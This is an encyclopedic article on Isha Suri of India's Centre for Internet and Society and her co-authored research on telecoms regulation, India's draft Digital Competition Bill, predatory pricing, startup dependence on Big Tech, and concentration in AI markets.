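# Isha Suri: research on competition and digital markets at India's Centre for Internet and Society

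## Her career and the Centre for Internet and Society

Isha Suri is a researcher on competition law and digital markets who has published since 2022 with the Centre for Internet and Society (CIS), an Indian non-profit. Competition law stops companies from using their size, or deals with one another, to shut out rivals. Suri mainly studies the largest technology companies, known as Big Tech, chiefly Google, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft. Her work bears on AI because these companies also own much of the computing power, data and customer access that AI products need, so whoever controls digital markets strongly influences who can build and sell AI. She does not do technical AI research.

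Nearly everything under her name has a co-author, and CIS submitted some of it to the Indian government as its own position, so it is often impossible to tell which ideas are hers.

### Posts and employer

The best evidence for Suri's position is the byline of *How the Telecom Act undermines personal liberties* (Kathuria and Suri, Indian Express, 25 January 2024), which lists her as Research Lead at CIS. Arindrajit Basu held the same title in January 2022, when he reviewed *Comments and Recommendations to the TRAI Consultation on Auction of Spectrum*, a paper on mobile spectrum by Raj, Song and Tiwari (2022). Suri may have been one of several leads, or she may have taken over his post. Her latest known work dates from April 2025. Whether she is still Research Lead in late 2026 is unconfirmed, as are her university training and the date she joined CIS.

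She probably came to CIS from telecoms economics. The Indian Council for Research on International Economic Relations (ICRIER), a Delhi think tank, lists an Isha Suri on its *Digital Economy Startups and Innovation (DESI)* page as part of the team, with Richa Sekhani and Mansi Kedia, for a study of the Indian telecom market that ran from January to July 2020. It is a fairly safe inference that this is the same woman, because the subject fits and her co-author in the Indian Express, Rajat Kathuria, was ICRIER's director and chief executive, according to *Rajat Kathuria*, a profile on the site of ITIF, an American technology think tank.

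If this is the same Isha Suri, she was working on competition before she joined CIS. The Competition Commission of India (CCI), the national competition regulator, launched the study and brought in ICRIER to help. According to ICRIER's *Market Study on the Telecom Sector in India*, the team examined revenue growth, market concentration and operators' financial health, and interviewed operators, equipment makers, content companies and officials. The CCI published a 30-page summary on 22 January 2021 but did not release the full study, according to *CCI Report on Market Study on the Telecom Sector in India*, a briefing by the law firm Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas. There is therefore no way to tell what any one team member contributed.

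The Centre for Internet and Society (2025), Suri's employer, describes its work as interdisciplinary research on the internet and digital technologies from policy and academic perspectives. In the first five months of 2025, it published a survey of 3,784 users of digital finance, a review of the privacy policies of Indian mental health apps and a brief on social protection for platform workers. It also announced a training camp for women who edit Wikimedia projects. One documented funder is the Mozilla Foundation, which sponsored the Centre's March 2025 study of open-source software in government apps.

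### Telecoms, surveillance and personal data

Suri's first known piece for a CIS audience is about spectrum, the radio frequencies that phone networks use. The Indian government auctions rights to them. Kathuria and Suri (2022) pointed out in the Indian Express on 29 October that spectrum is useful only with other infrastructure, which costs nearly twice as much to build in remote areas and earns far less there. CIS reposted the article with a notice that such pieces express their authors' own views unless CIS states otherwise.

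Suri made a fuller argument in a later submission to the Telecom Regulatory Authority of India (TRAI), written with Steve Song of Mozilla. The cover of Suri and Song (2022), *Comments and Recommendations to the TRAI Consultation on Telecommunication Infrastructure Sharing*, is dated 3 March 2022, but the year must be an error for 2023 because the text cites subscriber figures for July to September 2022.

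Suri and Song begin by observing that spectrum is scarce in cities but idle in much of the countryside. Licences cover 22 large service areas, drawn mostly along state borders, so a frequency costs the same in the small town of Dadri as in Lucknow, a state capital. An operator that has paid a high price will build where the customers are. By their figures, urban India had about 105 internet subscribers per 100 people, and rural India had about 38. At these high prices, the government had sold all the spectrum it offered in only one of seven auctions since 2010.

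One remedy is to make rural coverage a condition of operators' licences, but Suri and Song say many operators prefer to argue about whether they have complied, or pay the fine. They call this an "open secret" but concede that little documentation exists, which makes it one of the weaker steps in their argument. The other remedy is Wi-Fi, which needs no licence, but the law caps its power so low that matching the reach of one mobile base station can take dozens or even hundreds of access points.

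They propose a "use it or share it" rule. The company that won the auction keeps its licence, but the regulator may let a small local operator use any frequency the company leaves unused. The winner can no longer exclude everyone else, but it keeps its right to protection from interference. This is less severe than the older "use it or lose it" rule, under which an idle licensee forfeits the spectrum. The proposal had precedents in the United States, which had a three-tier sharing scheme in the 3.5 GHz band, and in Britain, which had offered local licences for unused mobile spectrum since 2019. Canada was still consulting.

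The case for sharing seems sound, since idle spectrum helps nobody and the winner loses little if a village network uses it. It is less clear how many villages would gain, because free spectrum doesn't solve the problems described in the October 2022 article, which are that infrastructure costs double and customers can pay little. The idea isn't Suri's own. The submission reuses parts of the January 2022 paper by Raj and colleagues and takes the rule from a 2021 paper by Michael Calabrese. Still, before writing about Google and Amazon, Suri was already dealing here with a large incumbent that holds an asset small rivals need and has little reason to let them in.

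The January 2024 article is about surveillance under the Telecommunications Act 2023, which replaced a telegraph law of 1885. Kathuria and Suri object first to the Act's definition of a telecommunication service, which they think is broad enough to cover WhatsApp and Gmail. The Act lets the government demand messages in an "intelligible format". Only the sender and the recipient can read an end-to-end encrypted message, so a provider could comply only by weakening the encryption. The Act also confirms the government's power to shut down internet services, but omits safeguards that the Supreme Court had set in *Anuradha Bhasin*, such as a test of whether a shutdown is proportionate.

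Their deeper complaint is about who checks the government. In India, a committee of only senior officials reviews interception orders, whereas in Britain judicial commissioners must approve the warrants. They are also scathing about the independence of the regulator, TRAI, where Kathuria worked from 1998 to 2006. They recall that the government dissolved the first TRAI, "only confirming who the 'boss' was". They call the separation of powers necessary for institutions to work, but not a panacea.

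Much of this follows, in places almost word for word, the Centre for Internet and Society's own comments on the Telecommunications Bill 2023, published in its *Telecom Blog*. Those comments are longer and offer better evidence. They cite research by Vrinda Bhandari and others to show how broadly officials interpret "public order", one of the grounds for interception. The researchers found orders against flying hot air balloons and carrying tiffin boxes into cinemas. The comments also cover data protection in more detail. CIS opposed a clause that would make some services identify their users by biometrics, arguing that fewer organisations should hold such data, and asked for an online way for users to withdraw their consent to messages.

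In March 2025, Suri co-wrote a paper specifically on data protection with Pallavi Bedi, Vipul Kharbanda, Shweta Mohandas and Anubha Sinha. It gave the government CIS's comments on the Digital Personal Data Protection Rules 2025, which fill in the detail of a 2023 Act. Her co-authors had done more work in the field. Bedi and Mohandas had just published a report, listed by the Centre for Internet and Society, on whether India needs a separate law for health data. Kharbanda published a study of advertising technology law the following month.

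CIS also works on access to knowledge, meaning copyright, patents and open access. For example, Sinha, Chaudhari and Lakshané wrote its 2016 comments on standard-essential patents, which a manufacturer must use to make a product that meets a technical standard. Suri has no known publications in this area.

Since 2024 Suri's work has been mostly about competition, usually written with Abhineet Nayyar, a colleague at CIS. The two prepared slides for an event on India's draft Digital Competition Bill, wrote the CIS submission on the bill with Bedi in May 2024, and later wrote an explainer on pricing and a report of a round table on startups. Suri is not an author of Nayyar's April 2025 essay on India's digital revolution, which adopts the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson's thesis that who gains from a technology depends on choices made by the political and economic elite of the time.

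### The law she writes about

India's general competition statute, the Competition Act 2002, bans agreements that restrict competition, such as price-fixing between rivals. It also bans the abuse of a dominant position, though being dominant is legal. Large mergers need clearance. The Competition Commission of India (CCI) enforces the Act. It can order an investigation, hear the company's defence, impose a fine and tell the company to change its conduct.

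Most of that is ex-post regulation, which means acting against a company after its harmful conduct has been investigated and proved. If an online marketplace lists its own products above those of the independent sellers who depend on it, the CCI has to define the relevant market, show that the marketplace dominates it, and show that the ranking was an abuse. Ex-ante regulation sets duties in advance for companies above a certain size or influence. Under such a duty, the marketplace would be barred from favouring its own products, and the regulator would need to prove only that it had done so. This is faster, but a rule written in advance may also forbid conduct that would have hurt nobody.

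Whether the trade is worth making depends a good deal on network effects, the gain in a service's value to its users as more people use it. On a messaging app, ten users make 45 possible pairs who can write to each other, and a hundred users make 4,950. Most of those pairs have no reason to write to each other, so the value does not grow a hundredfold, but the larger network still attracts users. Someone who prefers a rival app gains little by switching alone, because their family and friends are all on the old one. A better product can therefore lose to one with more users, and if that one gained its users unfairly, a fine some years later will not bring the users back.

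Regulators used to worry less about market power in technology. In a public lecture, the chairperson of the Competition Commission of India recalled that people had thought such power was temporary, because a newcomer would soon displace the leader, and that this view called for light-touch regulation. The large online platforms, however, have not been displaced so quickly.

Indian policymakers have disagreed about whether the 2002 Act can deal with digital markets. In 2019, a government review committee decided not to add network effects to the Act, according to the think tank Carnegie Endowment (2025). The committee reasoned that the Act was already "inclusive in nature" and let the CCI consider them. In 2022, a parliamentary committee on Big Tech put more weight on how digital markets differ from traditional ones. The earlier committee was probably right that the CCI may take network effects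 into account, but that doesn't address how long the regulator takes, which was the problem with the messaging app.

The government's draft Digital Competition Bill of 2024 proposed an ex-ante law. It was modelled on the European Union's Digital Markets Act and aimed to prevent anti-competitive conduct instead of punishing it afterwards, according to *Big Tech Lobbying in India*, an article by SOMO, a Dutch group that investigates multinational companies. Suri and Nayyar's slides, *Digital Markets and India*, listed the choice between these two approaches first, ahead of the thresholds for deciding which companies the bill should cover and whether the CCI had the capacity to enforce it.

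## The submission on India's draft Digital Competition Bill, May 2024

### How the draft bill would work

In February 2023 the Indian government set up a Committee on Digital Competition Law under the Ministry of Corporate Affairs. The parliamentary committee on Big Tech had identified ten anti-competitive practices in digital markets, and the new committee had to decide whether India needed ex-ante rules against them. A year later it reported that India did need such rules and attached a draft bill.

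The draft covers nine "core digital services": search engines, social networks, video-sharing platforms, messaging, operating systems, web browsers, cloud services, advertising and online intermediation (which includes marketplaces and app stores). A company that provides one of these becomes a Systemically Significant Digital Enterprise, with special duties, if it passes both a financial test and a user test. It passes the financial test if it has turnover in India of ₹4,000 crore (about $480 million), global turnover of $30 billion, a global market value of $75 billion, or ₹16,000 crore (about $1.9 billion) of goods sold through its platform in India. It passes the user test if it has 10 million end users or 10,000 business users in India. The CCI could also designate a company below these thresholds on qualitative grounds, such as network effects or the difficulty of switching to a rival.

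Under the Indian draft, a company passes the user test if it has enough end users or enough business users, so a marketplace with 12,000 sellers would pass even if it had only a million shoppers. ACT (2026), a trade association for app developers, pointed out in a letter to Parliament's finance committee that the European Union's Digital Markets Act requires both.

A designated company would have to deal fairly and transparently with its users. It could not favour its own products over those of other businesses on its platform, use those businesses' private data to compete with them, or make customers take one product to get another. It would need consent before combining someone's personal data from different services. The draft leaves much of the detail to the CCI, which would write regulations for each service. The maximum fine would be 10% of the company's global turnover in the preceding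 financial year.

### What the CIS researchers asked for

*Comments to the Draft Digital Competition Bill, 2024* (Nayyar, Suri and Bedi, 2024) supported the bill's central idea of ex-ante rules. The names are listed alphabetically by first name, so the byline doesn't show who wrote which parts.

The submission supports ex-ante rules mainly on the grounds that cases under the 2002 Act take too long in markets that change quickly, which is also why other countries have adopted such rules. It also argues that the listed services have already caused trouble in India, so the committee was not just copying a European list. Google, whose Play Store has over 95% of the app market, removed more than 200 Indian apps in early 2024 in a dispute over payment rules, then partly backed down. In October 2022 the CCI had fined Google ₹1,338 crore, roughly $160 million, over its conduct with Android, and Google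 took the case to the Supreme Court. The Android case only partly supports the argument about speed, because companies could appeal under the new law too, so it would probably shorten investigations more than litigation.

Nayyar and colleagues gave their support but warned about the CCI's capacity. The CCI and its investigation arm together had 195 sanctioned posts, but 71 were vacant, leaving about 124 people. The British regulator had more than 800 permanent staff, the European Commission's competition department over 870 and the Korean regulator about 600. These totals are a rough guide because the agencies don't all do the same work, but Japan had about 400 officials for anti-competitive conduct alone. Nayyar and colleagues wanted the CCI to fill its empty posts and also hire engineers, data scientists and product managers. According to COMPAD's *MoS Corporate Affairs responds in Parliament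 on Digital Competition Law*, a minister later told Parliament that examining the bill required no extra funding for the CCI, but the answer did not address who would enforce it.

Several of their requests concern the bill's scope. They wanted to add virtual assistants, which the Digital Markets Act covers and the Indian draft omits without explanation. Google, Amazon, Apple and Meta hold most of that market, and whoever runs an assistant influences which businesses its users hear about. The case for this request has since grown stronger. *Comments to Management Development Institute Regarding the Indian Ministry of Corporate Affairs' Market Study* (Coniglio, 2026), a response from the think tank ITIF, cites OpenAI's statement that its share of search had doubled from roughly 6% to 12% in six months. Coniglio takes this as proof that search needs no regulation, but it is at least as good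 a reason to ask who will control the assistants.

They also asked whether gig workers count as "business users". On a plain reading, the term covers both gig workers and sellers, but the committee drew on the European definition, which may cover only sellers. Their example was Urban Company, which sends beauticians, cleaners and plumbers to people's homes. The company presses its workers to buy its own products, and some women working through it alleged that it charged them for products they had never ordered. If such workers are business users, the duty of fair dealing might protect them.

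The three also ask for each service's specific duties to be written into the Act itself. The draft lets the CCI vary the duties according to "such other factors as it deems fit", which leaves companies unsure what will be required of them. This request is hard to reconcile with the submission's introduction, where they praise the draft's broad principles for giving the CCI flexibility. They answer that the consultation on duties should come before the law passes, and that the government can amend the law as new practices emerge. Companies would gain certainty, but amending an Act is slow, and the complaint about the existing law was that it was too slow.

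The draft takes its definition of consent for end users from the Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023. Nayyar and colleagues consider that Act weak because it does not require a company to tell people how long it will keep their data, whether it will share the data with others or whether the data will leave India. They wanted a definition that also excludes consent obtained through "dark patterns", designs that trick people, such as pre-ticked boxes. Without one, a ban on combining data without consent might achieve little, since most people click through any prompt to reach the service. The draft does not define consent for business users and leaves that to later regulations.

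Under the draft, the CCI must follow the government's written directions on questions of policy. The 2002 Act gives the government the same power but exempts technical and administrative matters, and the three wanted the bill to include that exemption. Suri and Kathuria had raised a similar concern in January 2024 about the telecom regulator's lack of independence. The three also wanted formal coordination between the CCI and other regulators, above all the Data Protection Board, and pointed to a British forum in which four regulators work together. The CCI had recommended such channels in its own telecom market study, which an Isha Suri worked on at ICRIER, but nobody had set them up.

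Finally, they were unhappy with whom the committee had consulted. By their count, over 20 of the 29 stakeholder submissions in its report came from technology startups, Big Tech and industry bodies. *Summary of Comments to the Draft Digital Competition Bill, 2024* (Nayyar, 2024), a shorter version that Suri reviewed, gives the figure as "nearly 20". Both figures are about two thirds of the total. Consumer groups, gig workers' unions and small sellers were missing.

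### Whether fines deter

The draft relies mostly on fines, and Nayyar and colleagues doubt that fines are enough. In the economic theory they cite, a fine deters only if the expected fine (the amount multiplied by the chance of having to pay it) at least equals the harm done or exceeds the company's gain. If regulators catch one abuse in four, the fine for an abuse that gains a company $1 billion must exceed $4 billion to make the abuse unprofitable.

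The submission's main example is Facebook, which the US Federal Trade Commission fined $5 billion in 2019 for violating users' privacy. The fine was nearly 9% of Facebook's 2018 revenue and almost 20 times the previous record for a privacy or data security penalty. Facebook had already told investors to expect a loss of $3 billion to $5 billion. Its profit was $22 billion in 2018 and $39.1 billion in 2023. The other example is Apple, which the Dutch regulator fined €5 million for each week it failed to let dating apps use other payment methods. According to the submission, Apple let the total reach €50 million instead of complying.

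The Apple case is weak evidence about the Indian draft. At €5 million a week, the fine comes to €260 million a year, far below the draft's maximum of 10% of global turnover. Facebook's fine is a better test because, at 9%, it was close to that maximum. But it was a single fine for years of conduct, and rising profits afterwards don't prove that it changed nothing. The three acknowledge that nobody has properly measured whether competition fines deter. They cite a 2020 report in which the European Court of Auditors found that the European Commission had no assurance that they do. This is a reason to doubt that fines work, but it doesn't show that they fail.

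Their better argument is about the companies' incentives, and they take it from the legal scholar Lina Khan. Google runs a search engine and also owns services that appear in the results, so it has a constant incentive to rank those services higher. The CCI found in 2018 that it had done so. A fine punishes the company but doesn't remove the incentive.

They therefore want the CCI to have two further kinds of remedy. A behavioural remedy orders a company to change what it does, for example to rank its own services by the same criteria as everyone else's. A structural remedy changes the company itself, for example by making it sell the business that competes with its customers. Behavioural orders still ask a company to act against its own interest, so someone has to monitor compliance, and the CCI is short of staff. Structural remedies remove the conflict of interest, but they are hard to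 undo, and users may lose the benefits of having the services together. Nayyar and colleagues don't say when a break-up would be justified, which is the largest gap in this part of their case. They are more definite about repeat offenders, suggesting rising fines (the European ceiling is 20% of global turnover) or a temporary ban on buying further core digital services.

*India's Digital Competition Bill* (2026), a paper from the American technology trade body CCIA, argues that favouring one's own products and bundling them often lower costs and improve security, and that companies should be able to defend themselves on those grounds. This objection is strongest against structural remedies, which would end useful kinds of integration along with harmful ones. The existing law has also become tougher. Under the 2002 Act, the CCI can now base penalties on global turnover and accept settlements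 and commitments from companies, according to a ministry answer on TaxGuru. Larger fines are therefore no longer much of a reason for a new Act, though the problem of incentives remains.

### Platform envelopment

Regulators reviewing mergers usually look hardest at a company that buys a competitor, or one that buys a supplier or customer on which its rivals depend. They give less scrutiny to deals between companies in unrelated markets, where they mainly worry that the buyer will bundle the two products. The parliamentary committee had included mergers in its list of ten anti-competitive practices, but the draft bill leaves them out.

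Nayyar and colleagues think this misses "platform envelopment", in which a company that dominates one platform market enters another by acquisition and bundles the two platforms. It already serves many of the users it needs, so it can cut the incumbent off from them. The network effects that had protected the incumbent then start to protect the newcomer.

They illustrate it with Google, following the economists Daniele Condorelli and Jorge Padilla. Google began with a search engine and entered mobile operating systems by bundling Android with it. People who used both generated data on both, which Google used to make money from advertising. That money paid for Android's expansion, and competitors that sold only an operating system had no such income. Android came to dominate, and in its 2022 decision the CCI found that Google had then used its position in Android app stores to protect its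 position in search.

The account is persuasive as history but harder to turn into a rule for merger review. Google bought Android in 2005, when it was a small startup, and a regulator would have had to foresee everything that followed. The early steps also looked like healthy competition, because Google was challenging established makers of phone software. The CCI has no power to examine mergers below its thresholds. India, like Germany and Austria, has a threshold based on the price of the deal, which covers expensive purchases of companies with little revenue but not cheap purchases.

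Their proposal is modest. Companies would notify the CCI of digital mergers under the new bill, and the CCI would consider network effects, economies of scale and feedback loops when it reviewed them. Alternatively, the CCI could publish guidelines, as Japan's regulator did in 2019. The Digital Markets Act already makes large platforms report planned acquisitions in the digital sector, and Nayyar and colleagues stress that the purpose is to gather information, not to block deals as such. ACT replies that the Competition Act already lets the CCI act against harmful mergers. The CCI can do so when a deal reaches it, but it may still clear harmful deals if it looks only for the older kinds of harm.

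### The case for relying on existing law

Indian companies opposed the bill along with American ones. According to CCIA, the food delivery companies Zomato and Swiggy and the hotel company Oyo argued that ex-ante rules would raise compliance costs and curb innovation. The CIS researchers partly accommodated these objections. They noted that the committee never explained its ₹16,000 crore threshold for goods sold, a measure that the Digital Markets Act doesn't use, and asked for a more transparent calculation so that the law would reach only companies that matter. But they also asked for separate thresholds for each service, which could make the law reach further. According to Nayyar's summary, identical thresholds might miss a company that dominates just one service.

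ACT worries instead about small firms that the CCI would never designate, because an app store with new duties might charge developers more, withdraw services or delay new features. It commissioned surveys of more than 1,000 small and medium-sized technology firms in the European Union, Britain and the United States, and six in ten of the European and British firms reported delays in getting access to the most advanced AI models. These are firms' own accounts, collected for an association that campaigns against regulation, and the reported losses are little guide to what developers might gain from, say, cheaper app stores. ACT's demand that India assess the effects on small firms and innovation before legislating is still reasonable, and the CIS submission does not estimate the bill's costs.

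Coniglio sees no market failure in any of the nine services, and points to growing markets and new Indian entrants. Konark Bhandari, writing for the Carnegie Endowment in August 2025, examined nine practices that the draft targets and argued that regulators should judge them case by case because many have benefits for competition. The article discloses support from Google India and Amazon Seller Services, both part of groups that the bill would very probably cover. SOMO describes this as a pattern in which Big Tech funded consultancies, think tanks and events that cast doubt on the bill. One such event, held by the news outlet MediaNama in April 2024, had funding from Meta and Google.

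Funding is a reason to read such work carefully, but it doesn't make the argument wrong, and not all the sceptics are companies or their lobbyists. CUTS is one of the consumer groups that Nayyar and colleagues wanted the committee to consult. According to The Pioneer's *CUTS urges CCI, Govt to probe anti-competitive practices in cloud markets* (2026), CUTS concluded in July 2026 that the 2002 Act could deal with most of the problems in cloud services, and warned against bringing cloud services under the bill too early.

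Much of the disagreement is about whether the CCI can act quickly enough under existing law. ACT thinks it can, with more expert staff, shorter litigation and greater use of interim orders, which restrain a company while a case is still running. The CIS researchers also want more staff but expect the delays to persist. If the CCI began finishing cases in months, their main argument for the bill would be much weaker.

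### What happened to the bill

Bhandari's article called the bill "recently withdrawn", but the government's statements describe a delay. On 21 July 2025, the Ministry of Corporate Affairs told the lower house of Parliament that it was still examining the comments and needed market studies before it considered ex-ante rules, according to an answer published on TaxGuru (2025). More than 100 stakeholders had responded, according to CAalley. Parliament's finance committee then again called for a shift to ex-ante regulation of digital markets, according to PRS Legislative Research's summary, *Evolving Role of Competition Commission of India*. The ministry repeated its position in the upper house on 19 August, two days before the article appeared, in another answer published on TaxGuru (2025).

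In November 2025 the ministry invited bids for a study of the thresholds and the list of services. Surabhi (2025), in *MCA plans market study on thresholds for Big Tech companies*, saw this as a possible revival of the bill. The Management Development Institute, a business school in Gurgaon, began the study in mid-2026. In July, Surabhi (2026) reported in *CCI may consider market study on digital economy* that the bill was "on the backburner". But CCIA expected the study to finish around October and thought a new draft could follow in December 2026 or February 2027. Neither a new bill nor the study's results seem to have appeared by early December. Parliament will probably meet again in the second half of the month, according to *Delimitation bills passed, Parliament's winter session likely in second half of December* (Hindustan Times, 2026).

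The study's questionnaire is the best indication of where the government is heading. According to CCIA, it tests much higher thresholds for business in India but leaves the global thresholds unchanged.

| Measure | 2024 draft | Under review in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Turnover in India | $480 million | $600 million, up to $3.6–6 billion |
| Goods sold through the platform in India | $1.92 billion | $1.92 billion, up to $9–12 billion |
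| End users in India | 10 million | 10 million, up to 250–500 million |
| Global turnover | $30 billion | Unchanged |
| Global market value | $75 billion | Unchanged |

Since a company is covered if it meets any one financial measure, this would exempt many Indian companies while Google, Amazon and the rest still met the global figures. It answers the complaint about startups, but CCIA calls the approach discriminatory. Coniglio warns that it could provoke an American trade investigation and asks India to keep its thresholds low, though critics complained in 2024 that they were too low.

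There is no clear sign that the government has taken up any of the CIS requests. The questionnaire lists the same nine services, without virtual assistants, although it asks whether to add others. The ministry is reconsidering the threshold for goods sold that Nayyar and colleagues had questioned, but reportedly to spare Indian platforms. Small businesses now have their own category among the respondents, but consumer groups and workers' unions have to tick "any other". In May 2026, Nayyar was still arguing for the bill in The India Forum's *The Case for Digital Competition Law in India*, this time as a way to deal with Big Tech's dominance of the AI supply chain.

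## Predatory pricing, startups and AI, from December 2024

### Discounts and predatory pricing

Deep discounting was among the anti-competitive practices that prompted the draft Digital Competition Bill, although customers usually welcome discounts. In *Predatory Pricing*, an illustrated explainer for lay readers, Nayyar and Suri (2024) show how to tell a legitimate discount from a predatory one, in which a company sells below cost to drive out competitors and later recovers the losses. Their four questions are whether the company dominates the market, prices below the cost of production, intends to limit competition, and can realistically recoup its losses.

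Suppose a food delivery company handles most of the orders in a city, a million a month. Each delivery costs it ₹60 and it charges ₹40, so it loses ₹2 crore (₹20 million) a month. Its only rival runs out of money after ten months, by which time the larger company has lost ₹20 crore. The company then raises its price to ₹70, makes ₹10 on each order and recovers its losses in 20 months. But if a new rival enters within six months and forces the price back down, the company recovers at most ₹6 crore and the plan fails. Intent is the hardest of the four to prove, because a price of ₹40 could also be an ordinary promotion.

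Nayyar and Suri think digital markets are especially vulnerable to predatory pricing. Personalised prices make it hard for customers and regulators to know what the normal price is. Network effects help the first company win a large share of the market, and it can then use low prices to keep newcomers out. They also argue that a platform active in several markets needn't wait to recoup its losses, because it can overcharge in another market that it dominates. This last argument is weaker than it looks. A company could use profits from hotel bookings to fund a price war in deliveries, but it could have kept those profits without a price war, so it still needs to gain something from the war.

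Their main Indian example is MMT-Go, the combined hotel-booking business of MakeMyTrip and Goibibo. The CCI fined it ₹223 crore (about $27 million) for predatory pricing "among other things", as they put it, so the amount doesn't show how seriously the CCI took the pricing. The case was pending before the appeal tribunal in December 2024, and its outcome is unconfirmed.

### The study of 419 startups

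In April 2025, Nayyar and Suri published *How Concentration Kills Innovation*, a study of how far Indian startups rely on Big Tech. They reviewed 419 startups with research help from Ayush Menon and Girish Chandra, then presented the results at an online round table on startup funding with entrepreneurs, economists, policy professionals and consultants. Over 87% of the startups depended on at least one Big Tech intermediary. Only 5% were multi-sided platforms, which serve two groups at once, as Google serves advertisers and people who search. Startups that had raised money before were about 60% more likely than the others to raise a new round.

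The discussion note doesn't explain how the researchers chose their sample of 419 companies. In their announcement on the CIS website, Nayyar and Suri write that they analysed three seasons of *Shark Tank India*, a television programme on which founders pitch to investors. Television producers pick companies that viewers will understand, which favours consumer brands. Such brands sell on Amazon and advertise on Instagram more than makers of factory software do, so the 87% may be too high for Indian startups in general, and the 5% too low.

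The note also doesn't define dependence. A company that would close if Google removed its app depends on Google much more than a company that rents servers from Amazon, and could rent them elsewhere, depends on Amazon. An app store also brings a small company customers it couldn't have reached alone, so using one isn't in itself a harm. Showing harm would require knowing how many of the roughly 365 dependent startups could leave, and whether those that couldn't got worse terms as a result. Google's removal of more than 200 Indian apps in early 2024 is better evidence on that point than the 87% figure.

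Nayyar and Suri use the 5% figure to introduce the market's "inability to self-correct", but it is weak evidence for that. Most businesses in any economy sell to one kind of customer, so one would expect a low share of platforms whether or not Big Tech had scared off challengers. It would also take only one successful platform to challenge Google.

The funding figure is even weaker evidence about Big Tech. If 30 in 100 startups without earlier funding raised money, then about 48 in 100 with earlier funding did. The simplest explanation is that good companies attract investors twice. Another, suggested at the round table, is that investors treat an earlier round as a sign of creditworthiness, much like a degree from a famous university. Isolating an effect of Big Tech would require comparing dependent startups with independent ones. The researchers report no such comparison, and at most 54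 of the 419 startups were independent. They rightly call the analysis preliminary.

The round table provides a separate kind of evidence, the views of its participants. They described the relationship between a platform and a startup as symbiotic in theory but lopsided in practice. Their clearest example was the app store, where startups must be present but have no say over Google's rules on advertising, payments or revenue sharing. They also attributed the lack of Indian challengers partly to Indian investors' low appetite for risk and preference for apps over expensive infrastructure, which have little to do with Google's conduct. Nayyar and Suri accept this in their conclusion, which is more cautious than the title, *How Concentration Kills Innovation*, because they cite a shortage of patient capital alongside Big Tech's first-mover advantage.

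### How AI startups become tied to incumbents

Nayyar and Suri find it hard to imagine current AI systems without Big Tech, because those few companies supply much of what AI startups need. Many people had expected AI to unseat Big Tech.

Cloud credits are free computing time that a cloud provider gives a startup to spend on the provider's services. They save the startup money when it has the least, but it builds its product around that provider's tools and often on that provider's AI models. When the credits run out, switching providers means transferring data and rewriting software. In its May 2024 research on Indian computing, the Carnegie Endowment heard similar complaints that startups found it difficult to move their data to another provider as their needs changed, and that the terms of discounts and credits were not always transparent.

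Big Tech companies also influence which inventions get funding, through their own venture capital arms. According to Nayyar and Suri, this sways independent investors too, who then prefer startups that fit Big Tech's plans. This is plausible, since investors want to sell the startup one day and Big Tech is a likely buyer. But it can't be tested with Nayyar and Suri's data, because they don't report who the earlier investors were.

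Nayyar and Suri also cite a 2024 report by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority, which found over 90 partnerships and strategic investments linking Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and the chipmaker Nvidia to the market for foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other companies build products. SOMO's *The real winners of the AI Race* describes a typical deal, in which Microsoft gave OpenAI computing infrastructure in exchange for the exclusive right to sell access to OpenAI's GPT models through its Azure cloud. The cloud companies also control much of the access to customers. Euronews (2025) reported that SOMO studied 12 AI startups and found that nine hosted their models on platforms run by Amazon, Microsoft or Google. When the European Parliament wanted a model for its archives, it could choose only among those on Amazon's cloud, which held an EU contract.

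In a "killer acquisition", a large company buys a promising startup to shut it down. Participants at the round table thought that AI companies instead face what they called a "reverse killer acquisition", in which Big Tech buys a technology to use it and get ahead of possible challengers. The startup's product survives as part of the incumbent. Participants also worried about deals to share data and infrastructure, which help a startup at first but may leave it too dependent later. They thought the danger was greatest for a startup with an advantage over its local peers, such as exclusive access to a valuable dataset.

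Each of these steps can happen, but it is harder to establish how often they leave a market less competitive. The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a report by the American regulator's staff, examined such deals without assessing whether anyone had broken the law. In 2026 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, described a "mixed picture", with lively competition in foundation models and lasting structural risks at other layers of the industry. OpenAI complicates the argument because its deal with Microsoft tied it to one incumbent, yet it has since become a serious rival to another, Google, in search. A partnership can strengthen competition in one market while weakening it in another, and a count of 90 deals doesn't show which effect is larger.

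This is a reason to review the deals one by one, but merger review may not cover them. It usually begins when one company buys another or gains influence over it. A cloud contract with an exclusivity clause and a small shareholding may do neither, even if it leaves the startup with no alternative. Participants in the round table suggested that regulators examine such contracts, including minority investments. In 2024 the CIS researchers proposed a duty to notify digital mergers, but it wouldn't cover a partnership unless the law counted it as a merger. Nayyar and Suri list how to adapt merger review to AI partnerships as an open question, and they don't say what size of stake or length of exclusivity should trigger a review.

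### Remedies and public alternatives

Most of the legal remedies from the round table build on the 2024 submission: ex-ante rules, market studies of particular sectors and a review of whether penalties work. Two ideas go further. One is collective abuse of dominance, which would let the CCI act against several companies that dominate a market together. The other is abuse of superior bargaining power, which would cover a company that doesn't dominate its market but whose business partners depend on it too heavily to refuse it. Both fit cloud services well, since three companies together hold most of the market but none does alone. The second could also cover many ordinary contracts between large and small firms, and the note doesn't define a limit.

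A more doubtful suggestion is that regulators should consider foreign cases against Google, Meta and Microsoft before presuming these companies innocent in India for lack of local evidence. Foreign cases are a good guide to what to investigate, but market shares and contracts differ between countries, and the CCI would still have to prove what happened in India.

The technological remedy is digital public infrastructure, meaning shared systems with open standards that any company can join. India's best-known example is the Unified Payments Interface (UPI), which lets customers of different banks and payment apps pay one another. The Open Network for Digital Commerce (ONDC) is meant to do the same for online shopping and charges no commission. Participants thought such networks could become a viable alternative to private platforms, and many preferred ONDC's technical design to UPI's.

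They also doubted that good design would be enough, because a late entrant, even a public one, would struggle to dislodge a platform that already has the users, and Big Tech could find new technical ways to continue the same conduct. The second problem has already arisen on UPI, where Google runs a payment app, Google Pay. In March 2025 the appeal tribunal upheld the CCI's finding that Google had used its power over app stores to protect the app, according to the law firm AZB & Partners. An open network stops its owner from excluding rivals, but a company can still use a monopoly in another market to win on the network.

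### Suri's work since April 2025

Suri has since studied whether the public approach could work for AI computing. Franz, in *How our AI & Market Power Fellows are fighting back*, describes a project in which Suri, Shyam Krishnakumar and Titiksha Vashist explore whether open cloud computing, built as digital public infrastructure, could be a viable alternative to the concentrated market. Technologists in Bengaluru had already proposed something similar in their Open Cloud Compute project. It would link many very small data centres through common standards, so that a small business could find and compare offers of computing power from different providers.

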